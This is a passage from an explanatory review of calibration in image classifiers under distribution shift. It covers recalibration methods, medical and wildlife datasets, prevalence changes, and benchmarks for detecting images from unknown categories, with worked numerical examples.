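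The natural shifts gave similar results. Recalibration greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. It worsened EVA's even on ImageNetV2. It helped ResNet and ViT on both sets, though more on ImageNetV2, and made almost no difference to Swin on any of the data. The flexible curves lost their advantage over temperature scaling as the shift grew, and they did worse than temperature scaling on ViT at severity 5.

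Even under severe shift, the newer models still had lower calibration error than the older ones after recalibration. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend ConvNeXt, and note that temperature scaling easily corrects its error on clean data. The ImageNet-A result is a reason for caution about temperature scaling when severe shifts are expected. Its effect also depends on the measure used. In *Beyond Accuracy*, temperature scaling was raising ECE by severity 4 of simulated cloud, but it still improved the negative log-likelihood at severity 5.

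### Medical images bring back the older pattern

To see whether these findings hold outside ordinary photographs, Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT to four medical tasks. They started from the ImageNet weights and trained only a new final layer, then the whole network.

| Task | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumors in ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | 2 |
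| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal disease in optical scans | 109,309 | 4 |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they respond to local patterns such as edges and textures. The breast result deserves less weight because the dataset has only 780 images. Even if all of them were used for testing, 15 equal bins would hold only 52 each, and at 90% accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3 points between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

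Recalibration worked about as well on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three tasks. The two temperature-based methods were the most reliable, whereas the flexible curves had done better on clean ImageNet.

The team also applied 15 corruptions to the skin images, some specific to the field, such as black corners and characters on the picture. This time, calibration error rose with classification error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest calibration error overall. Since the model designs were the same as before, the team concluded that ECE fell on ImageNet because of the training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar data.

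### Are the old corruptions still unfamiliar?

Noise, blur and compression were rare in ImageNet's training photographs but are common on the web, so models trained on web images may find ImageNet-C familiar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images with captions. They built LAION-C as a replacement for ImageNet-C, using six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

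- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of a similar color.
- Glitched moves strips of the picture sideways and separates its color channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

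Each distortion has five levels. The base images come from ImageNet's validation set, with 273 for each of 16 broad categories such as "dog" or "boat". Distorting them produces 131,040 images. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

To test whether LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a network computes for two collections of images:

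$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of each collection's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also cite models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence. They tuned the strongest level until people or a vision transformer could only guess, so the test was bound to be hard.

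The table gives some of the results. Clean accuracy is measured across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy on LAION-C. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C average | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
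| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on LAION | 87.6 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 71.4 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Best of 19 people | – | 55.2 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

On average, the best models did better than the best person, mostly because of the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. Some models could classify pictures in which stickers hid almost the whole object, probably by using the remaining background. Models also ranked differently than on ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six ranked in the opposite order.

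Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the ViT-H model on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%. Most of the distorted images must therefore still contain enough information to be classified, and much of the original difficulty came from the model's unfamiliarity with the distortions.

LAION-C measures accuracy rather than calibration, and the three newer models in the 2025 study were pretrained on ImageNet, not LAION, so it doesn't show that familiarity caused their falling ECE. It does suggest a harder test for them. The distortions lowered the ViT-H model's accuracy by about 43 points, from 99.8% on clean images from the 16 categories. If a model that started ten points underconfident lost that much accuracy, its confidence would have to fall by at least 23 points for it to end up no more than ten points overconfident.

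Similarity between training and test images matters less for some of ImageNet's other shifted sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near-duplicates of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. They found them in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the pictures and in ImageNet's training set for 0.04%. ImageNet-R was also closer to LAION than to ImageNet's training images.

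They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test picture than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Removing 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on it from 50.2% to 44.8%, and removing 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on it from 72.9% to 69.5%. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on clean images, would get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches explain little of CLIP's advantage. But CLIP still trained on many other drawings, so drawings in general were not a new kind of image for it.

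Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference between LAION and ImageNet's training set in their similarity to ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, the two natural shifts in the 2025 calibration study. Pretraining on web images should therefore give a model less of an advantage on these two sets than on drawings or on ImageNet-C's noise and blur.

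## Eight tasks with natural shifts, from hospitals to wildlife cameras

A classifier in use is more likely to encounter scans from an unfamiliar machine, or photos from a camera in a new forest, than images with Gaussian noise added at five severity levels. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration under eight such natural shifts. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. One recalibration method had looked best on corrupted images because it used extra data. Many of the gains in calibration under shift came with worse calibration on in-distribution images.

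### Results on corrupted images may not carry over

The early evidence is about accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* computed each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its clean accuracy predicts, and compared the results for synthetic and natural shifts. Brightness, saturation and two kinds of blur were among the better predictors of natural robustness, but no synthetic shift correlated highly with all the natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, so the weak correlations may be partly due to which corruptions are usually chosen.

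In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image set but consistently reduced it on satellite images. They also cite a case where training with artificial blur helped networks on naturally blurry photographs.

In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, a more recent comparison that includes calibration, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on both kinds of shift. One was AugMix, which had helped on ImageNet-C in earlier tests.

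| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, AugMix | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1% | 82.5% | 23.5% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.4% | 59.9% | 41.2% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3% | 14.5% | 25.8% | 22.6% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 86.8% | 71.0% | 12.2% | 17.0% |
| Photos from new camera traps | 77.5% | 49.1% | 15.0% | 22.2% |
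| Satellite images from later years | 52.3% | 27.5% | 41.9% | 48.7% |

AugMix cut the ECE by at least half on the two CIFAR sets, but it worsened both accuracy and calibration on all three natural shifts. The accuracy losses are so large that its image edits were probably a poor fit for these tasks. AugMix also lost accuracy on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet, so its results don't divide perfectly between synthetic and natural shifts. Temperature scaling could not restore the lost accuracy, but it removed most of the calibration gap on the camera-trap and satellite images, where AugMix then had a slightly lower ECE than ordinary training.

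### Tissue slides and camera traps

Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a collection of ten data sets, around the idea of a domain: a group of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera. If $P_d$ is the distribution of images and labels in domain $d$, the training and test data are two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

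One way to create a shift is to hold out whole domains, so that the training set has no data from the test domains. Another is to keep the same domains but change their proportions, for instance by testing only on satellite images from Africa when most training images show the Americas.

Camelyon17 tests a network on patches from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Each patch is a 96 by 96 pixel image from a slide of a breast-cancer patient's lymph-node tissue, and the network decides whether it contains tumor. Laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible, and earlier work suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals. The dataset has 455,954 patches from five hospitals. In the version that Roschewitz and colleagues used, three hospitals supply the training and in-distribution test patches, and the other two supply 34,904 and 85,054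 shifted patches. Half the patches in every split contain tumor, so the frequency of disease does not change.

iWildCam holds out cameras. Ecologists fix a camera in place, and heat or motion triggers it. The network has to name the animal, choosing among 182 categories. The 203,029 photos come from 323 cameras, more than 200 of them in the training set. A new camera brings different light, colors, angles and vegetation, and also a different mix of animals. Because rare species matter most to ecologists, the usual score is macro F1, which first combines precision and recall for each species and then gives every species equal weight. Calibration studies generally compute ECE over all photos, so common animals dominate it.

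These sets contain fewer independent tests than their size suggests. A result on 85,054 patches from one hospital can be a very precise estimate of performance at that hospital but weak evidence of performance at another.

Koh and colleagues also chose shifts that substantially lowered performance and left out several candidates that did not, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different places. Researchers can therefore use WILDS to study how networks behave when a natural shift lowers performance, but not to estimate how often that happens.

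Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* that much of the performance loss on Camelyon17 came from the networks' batch-normalization layers, so they left the dataset out of their main comparison.

### Earlier tests of Bayesian methods

Seligmann and colleagues compared Bayesian methods on six other WILDS sets and reported the signed calibration error alongside the ECE. They also built ensembles from each method by training it several times. On the image-classification tasks, the ensembles were more accurate and generally better calibrated than single models. But where single models were already fairly well calibrated, their ensembles tended to be underconfident. On iWildCam, for example, the best-calibrated single models used the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, but their ensemble was the most underconfident.

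Results for the Laplace approximation also depend a lot on the task. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found it significantly better calibrated than an ordinary network on WILDS data and competitive with ensembles. In the later comparison, it did well on iWildCam but was significantly less accurate than the other methods on satellite images and microscope images of cells.

On two text tasks, ensembles brought almost no benefit. All the members started from the same pretrained network, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that they ended up with nearly the same solution. If so, their predictions would differ too little for averaging to help. But the image ensembles also started from common pretrained weights and still improved, so the shared start cannot be the whole explanation.

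In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network's uncertainty helps to decide which patients a doctor should see. They trained networks to detect sight-threatening retinal damage caused by diabetes, using 35,126 images from the United States, and tested them on 2,929 images from India taken with different equipment. They set aside each network's most uncertain cases for referral and scored the network on the rest.

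| | Plain network | Variational inference | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, United States | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| ECE, India | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy, India, no referral | 86.2% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy, India, half referred | 87.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy, India, 70% referred | 85.4% | 92.7% | 90.1% |

The plain network and variational inference had the same ECE on the Indian images, but only variational inference was useful for referral. After referring the 70% of cases it was least confident about, the plain network was slightly less accurate on the rest than it had been on the full set.

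The usual diagnostic score is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. For the plain network, this score rose from 87.4% in the United States to 92.2% in India, so the problem could not be seen from it. Among the cases left after 70% were referred, the score was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Both networks tended to be more certain on Indian images than on American ones. For the plain network, a random Indian image had higher entropy than a random American one only 37.6% of the time, although accuracy was 2.4 points lower in India. For the ensemble, it was 41.7% of the time. By this measure, both networks failed the weakest of the three demands, that uncertainty should rise under shift.

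### 420 models on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues studied techniques that work with ordinary training and excluded Bayesian methods. The last column of the table marks the tasks where they list a change in how common the categories are.

| Task | Categories | Source of training images | Source of shifted images | Frequencies change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, animals | 17 | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes | No |
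| Entity30, broad mix of objects | 30 | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes | No |
| Camelyon17, tumor tissue | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals | No |
| Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | 2 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Yes |
| Retinal images, grade of diabetic damage | 5 | United States | France and India | Yes |
| Mammograms, breast density | 4 | One scanner model | Five other models, and a second image type from the first | No |
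| iWildCam, animal species | 182 | Some cameras | Other cameras | Yes |
| DomainNet, everyday objects | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches | Yes |

For each task they trained six architectures from random starting weights: two ResNets, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet, a Vision Transformer and a ConvNeXt. They also fine-tuned four foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large collections of data so that they can be adapted later. For the four medical tasks they added a fifth, trained on biomedical images and text. They used five versions of training for each network, which gave 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

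The five versions were trained with different losses: ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularization, both together, and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy for an image by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the true category, so images for which $p$ is already high get less weight.

For networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated, combining smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination halved the ECE relative to ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no special loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so a developer who can recalibrate has little reason to change the training.

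Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images and with every recalibration method. The benefit came from pretraining rather than size. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer was better calibrated when it started from pretrained weights than when one of the same size was trained from scratch. Some of the benefit may come from similar images in the pretraining data, since web collections contain plenty of clip art and sketches, but that explanation is less likely for mammograms.

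### The lead came from the extra images

Ten recalibration methods took part. The most elaborate was energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon introduced in 2024 and which had the best published results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It gives each image its own temperature, based on a quantity called the energy of its logits:

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A network that produces large logits for an image gives it a low energy. The method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified calibration images. It fits another, $P_2$, to the energies of misclassified images together with some pictures unrelated to the task. The temperature is then

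$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two further fitted numbers. With positive values for these, an image whose energy is typical of right answers keeps more of its confidence, and an image whose energy is typical of errors loses some.

The unrelated pictures are photographs of textures, which the competing methods had never received. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore gave the same pictures to temperature scaling and two more flexible methods, and also ran energy-based calibration without them. Because a texture belongs to none of the categories, they labelled each picture with equal probability for every category.

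When all methods had equal access to the texture images, temperature scaling was at least as good as energy-based calibration and was the most consistent method across the tasks. A statistical test over all combinations of task and architecture found that adding the textures had a significant effect under shift, but that the methods using them did not differ significantly from each other. The textures helped even on medical tasks, whose images look nothing like them.

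Why should photographs of textures improve the calibration of a mammogram classifier? For temperature scaling, the answer follows from the loss. Let $\beta = 1/T$, and let $\bar z$ be the average of the $K$ logits for a texture. With equal target probabilities, the loss for that picture and its slope are

$$\ell(\beta) = \log\sum_k e^{\beta z_k} - \beta \bar z, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_k z_k - \bar z \;\ge\; 0$$

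The slope cannot be negative, because the softmax gives more weight to larger logits. Every texture therefore pushes $\beta$ down, which raises the temperature. Because the same temperature applies to all images, the textures just lower confidence on all of them.

The two-category example used earlier for the 2019 benchmark shows the size of the effect. The network's logits differ by 4 on familiar images and by 3 on shifted ones. Suppose they also differ by 4 on textures, and that the developer adds one texture for every ten calibration images.

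| Invented example | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence, temperature fitted without textures (1.82) | 90% | 84% |
| Confidence, temperature fitted with textures (2.17) | 86% | 80% |

The textures reduce overconfidence on shifted images from 24 points to 20 but create 4 points of underconfidence on familiar ones. If a point of underconfidence counts as much as a point of overconfidence, the textures help overall only when about half the images or more are shifted.

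One texture for every ten calibration images is also the ratio Roschewitz and colleagues recommend. The best amount varied by task, but this ratio balanced calibration on familiar and shifted data well for most tasks and methods. They chose it using results from the same eight tasks, so it may suit these tasks somewhat better than a new one.

Another method that adjusts confidence image by image, using distances between internal features, helped considerably on mammograms. It worsened calibration on Camelyon17 with some recalibration methods and made little difference on several other tasks.

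Access to extra data can distort a comparison even if no method trains on it. Band and colleagues chose their networks' settings once with only American validation images and once with some Indian images as well. Including the Indian images significantly improved both accuracy and referral on the Indian test images. They ask researchers to declare which kind of validation data they used, since otherwise a method may look better than others only because its developers had access to shifted data.

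### Ensembles and the price of lower confidence

Earlier retests had raised doubts about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Roschewitz and colleagues formed ensembles from random groups of three trained models. Under shift, these were better calibrated than single models, whichever recalibration strategy was used, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results in the study.

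However, the textures often made ensembles less well calibrated. Calibration under shift declined on the retinal images, mammograms and Camelyon17, and calibration on familiar images declined even more. The likely reason, as with ensembles trained with mixup, is that ensembling and the textures both lower confidence, and their effects add up.

Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging led to lower ECE under shift than fitting one temperature to the average. On familiar images, fitting one temperature to the average gave lower ECE for five of the eight tasks. This fits the earlier cat-and-dog example, in which averaging calibrated networks made the ensemble underconfident, and a temperature fitted afterward removed the underconfidence that would have helped under shift.

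On five tasks (Living17, Entity30, Camelyon17, chest X-rays and retinal images), single models trained from scratch that were better calibrated under shift tended to be worse calibrated on familiar images. Softer training targets, textures and early recalibration may all improve calibration under shift by making a network start out underconfident, as some newer ImageNet models do. The published plots can't confirm this for every method because they show only ECE and the Brier score, not the signed error.

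Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison included AugMix, tried to escape the trade-off during training. They remove fine detail from a share of the training images, so that the network relies less on textures that may change from one source to the next. On its own, this harmed calibration on clean images. They therefore compute two gradients at each training step. One, $g_{\text{main}}$, belongs to the classification loss on all the images, and the other, $g_{\text{cal}}$, to a calibration error on the unfiltered ones. If the two conflict, meaning that their product is negative, they use

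$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cal}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{cal}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{main}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (0, 1)$, the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(3, 0)$. A small enough step still reduces the classification loss and leaves the calibration error on the training images about the same.

| ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
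|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered images only | 11.5% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| Gradient correction only | 2.2% | 18.6% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Both | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 10.5% |

On these sets the combination nearly removed the trade-off, but the results on Camelyon17 are less clear. With a small Vision Transformer, the full method reduced ECE on the shifted patches from 16.3% to 10.1% compared with ordinary training, but raised it from 6.7% to 7.8% on the patches that Zhang and colleagues count as in-distribution. Accuracy fell by more than six points on both sets of patches. With a Swin transformer, the method also raised in-distribution ECE, but it increased accuracy on the shifted patches from 82.7% to 91.5%.

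### How a change of prevalence breaks calibration

Unlike corrupted copies, natural test sets can differ from the training data in several ways at once. A new hospital may have a different scanner, a different share of sick patients and different doctors writing the labels. Roschewitz and colleagues list changes of scanner, prevalence and population together for both the chest X-rays and the retinal images. If calibration gets worse there, the result alone does not show which change was responsible.

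A change in how common a disease is can do this even if every scan looks the same as before. Suppose scans are either suspicious or clear, and 80% of patients with the disease have a suspicious scan, compared with 10% of those without it. A network is trained at a hospital where 20% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients there, 160 ill and 80 healthy ones have suspicious scans, so the network correctly learns to answer "ill" with 67% confidence for suspicious scans. For clear scans it answers "healthy" with 95% confidence. Two other hospitals then use the network unchanged.

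| Invented example | 20% ill | 5% ill | 50% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious scans: confidence in "ill" | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Suspicious scans: patients who are ill | 67% | 30% | 89% |
| Clear scans: confidence in "healthy" | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Clear scans: patients who are healthy | 95% | 99% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% | 85% |
| Mean confidence | 88% | 91% | 82% |
| ECE | 0 | 8.6 points | 17.1 points |

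At the hospital where 5% of patients are ill, accuracy rises but calibration gets worse. At the one where 50% are ill, mean confidence is only 3 points below accuracy, but the ECE is 17 points, because the network is underconfident about suspicious scans and overconfident about clear ones. No temperature can correct both errors, because changing it raises or lowers both confidences together.

If the scans of ill and healthy patients really look the same as before, and the new prevalence is known, the correction is simple. With old frequencies $\pi_k$ and new ones $\pi'_k$, Bayes' rule gives

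$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

For a suspicious scan at the hospital where 50% of patients are ill, the formula multiplies the odds of illness by 4, from 2:1 to 8:1. This gives the correct probability, 89%. A new scanner or stain breaks the assumption behind the formula, so the corrected probabilities may also be wrong.

A developer can also introduce a mismatch in prevalence through training. Only 19.6% of the American training images in the retinopathy benchmark showed sight-threatening disease, so Band and colleagues gave the rarer category more weight in the loss. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would give probabilities suited to a population in which half the patients are ill, and would report a true risk of 20% as about 51%. Its calibration could therefore improve at a clinic with more disease, even if it handled the new images no better.

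Incorrect labels can also make a network look overconfident. Suppose a network for a two-category task classifies 90% of patients correctly and reports 90% confidence, but 10% of the recorded labels at the new hospital are wrong, independently of the network's errors. Its answers then match the recorded labels in 82% of cases ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), so it appears overconfident by 8 percentage points. Band and colleagues note that some labels in their retinal data are incorrect.

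Researchers with labelled test images can at least separate out the effect of prevalence. At the invented hospital with 50% ill, counting each ill patient 0.4 times and each healthy one 1.6 times restores the original mix, and the ECE returns to zero. Any error that remained after reweighting would come from appearance, population or labels. Band and colleagues balanced the categories in their Indian test set to find out why the diagnostic score had improved there, and found that class proportions did not explain the improvement. But that score compares an ill patient with a healthy one and hardly depends on how many there are of each, so the check doesn't show how much of the calibration error came from prevalence.

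## Test sets of images from unknown categories

A wildlife camera will sometimes photograph an animal that is not on its classifier's list of species, so the classifier has no right answer to choose. To test for this, researchers show a classifier images from its known categories and images from unknown ones, then check whether it is more uncertain about the unknown ones. Most papers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Several popular OOD test sets contain many objects from the known categories, so even a perfect detector would score poorly on them. Detectors also tend to flag familiar objects in unusual-looking pictures as unknown, which is a problem when a system has to cope with both new objects and bad weather.

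### How to score a detector

A detector gives each image a score and flags the image as unknown if the score is below a threshold. Confidence is the usual baseline score. Separate histograms of the scores for known and unknown images, like those Ovadia and colleagues drew for entropy, show how much the two sets of scores overlap.

The AUROC summarizes the overlap in one number. Here it is the chance that a random image from a known category scores higher than a random image from an unknown category, with ties counting as half. The error-detection AUROC used for shifted images instead compares the scores of right and wrong answers.

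| Invented example: confidence | 95% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known images (20) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown images (20) | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

These images form 400 pairs of one known and one unknown image. The known image has the higher confidence in 307 pairs, and 61 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (307 + 30.5)/400, or 84%.

The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, and its meaning depends on which images count as positive. If known images are positive, the threshold must accept 95% of them. In the example, accepting every image with at least 60% confidence lets in 19 of the 20 known images but also 13 of the 20 unknown ones, so the rate is 65%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, counts unknown images as positive. The detector must then flag 95% of the unknown images, which in the example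 means flagging every image with 80% confidence or less. That also flags 8 of the 20 known images, so the rate is 40% for the same predictions.

The usefulness of a detector depends on how common unknown images are, but neither measure does. If 100 of every 10,000 images are unknown, a detector using the 60% threshold from the example flags 35 unknown images and 495 known ones, so only about 7% of the images it flags are unknown.

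The expected calibration error (ECE) is not useful for images from unknown categories. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, point out that a classifier always misclassifies these images, so its ECE on them equals its mean confidence, which is 61% in the example. A very high temperature would lower the ECE without making known and unknown images easier to tell apart.

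### Known objects in the unknown images

Researchers usually build test sets of unknown categories for ImageNet classifiers from other photo collections, choosing images whose labels are not among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. But a photograph labelled "bedroom" may show a pillow, which is an ImageNet category. If a classifier confidently predicts "pillow", the test counts its confidence as a failure even though the picture does show one.

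Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the popular test sets for images containing objects from ImageNet's categories. In some sets, more than half of the images did. The share was 41.6% in SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from 980 supposedly unknown categories, and 38.2% in the set that Galil and colleagues used.

It is easy to work out how much this can distort a score. Let $c$ be the contaminated share of the unknown images, $A_u$ the AUROC on the truly unknown ones and $A_k$ the AUROC on the contaminated ones. The measured value is

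$$A = (1-c)\,A_u + c\,A_k$$

If the detector scores the contaminated images like ordinary known images, $A_k$ is 50%. A perfect detector, with an $A_u$ of 100%, then gets only $1 - c/2$. The table applies this formula to the measured contamination rates. In the last column, known images are the positive class.

| Test set | Contaminated images | Highest AUROC | Lowest false-positive rate at 95% recall |
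|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| Set of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% | 80.9% | 36.3% |
| No contamination | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A real detector could exceed these limits by giving contaminated images low scores, perhaps because they show several objects at once. Its AUROC would then rise because it flagged images that the classifier may have labelled correctly, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose 40% of a test set is contaminated. One detector has an AUROC of 90% on the truly unknown images and 50% on the contaminated ones, which gives 74% overall. Another has 80% and 70%, which gives 76%. The second detector ranks higher, although it is 10 points worse on the truly unknown images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that contamination heavily distorts the evaluation of real methods and that their ranking depends on the test set.

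Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images from 64 categories. They inspected each image to confirm it contained no object from ImageNet's categories. They also added simple synthetic images as basic tests, and some detectors failed even on those. Because NINCO covers few categories, results may depend on which ones they chose. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a larger set, also selected by hand. It has 31,807 images from 637 categories, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

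### Why easy pairs reveal little

The 2019 Google benchmark tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographed house numbers. These differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in content, but also in simpler ways such as color, texture and composition. A detector can use these simpler differences to separate the two collections even if it cannot notice a new kind of animal. Galil and colleagues argue that most test sets are small and unlike the training data, which makes detectors look better than they are. Some older sets also contained visible processing artifacts, and Zhang and colleagues excluded two of them because the artifacts made detection trivial.

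Choosing unknown images from the same source as the known ones removes most of these clues. For CIFAR-10, the unknown images can come from the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, since both datasets were drawn from the same larger set of small images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a benchmark from ImageNet's validation set.

Zhang and colleagues therefore report results for near and far unknown images separately. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and a small-image version of ImageNet, and the far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group contains plant photographs from iNaturalist, textures, and a selection from Open Images, a large web collection. They divided the ImageNet sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so the near group is harder partly because of how it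 was chosen.

The table compares a few methods that work with an already trained network. One uses energy, as did one recalibration method in the natural-shift study. The nearest-neighbor method measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the most similar training images. ASH removes most of the network's internal signals for an image before computing a score.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
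|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbors | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Of these methods, ASH was the best on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbors did best on CIFAR-10 but worst on the near group for ImageNet. On ImageNet, ASH improved on plain confidence by 10.5 points for the far group but only 2.2 for the near group, so progress measured on easy sets overstates progress on hard ones. Temperature scaling made little difference to detection, though it can greatly reduce calibration error.

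Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on the near group was slower because its images are harder and because earlier work concentrated on far sets. Contamination probably contributes too. If the highest achievable score is about 79% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, a perfect detector would average only about 90% on the near group.

Far images are not always easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, plain confidence had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group. A poor score on far images is informative because they are usually easy, though a good score is only weak evidence that a method works well.

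The choice of unknown categories also affects how methods compare when all the images come from realistic sources. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) sorted categories from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes, into known and unknown by how similar they are in meaning to the training categories. Different measures of similarity gave different benchmarks, and the detection methods performed differently on them.

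### Strange inputs can raise confidence

In an earlier study, *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from tables of patient measurements. They then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and checked whether the models became more uncertain. For most models, the AUROC fell as the values became more extreme and ended far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the models were more confident about patients with altered measurements than about real ones.

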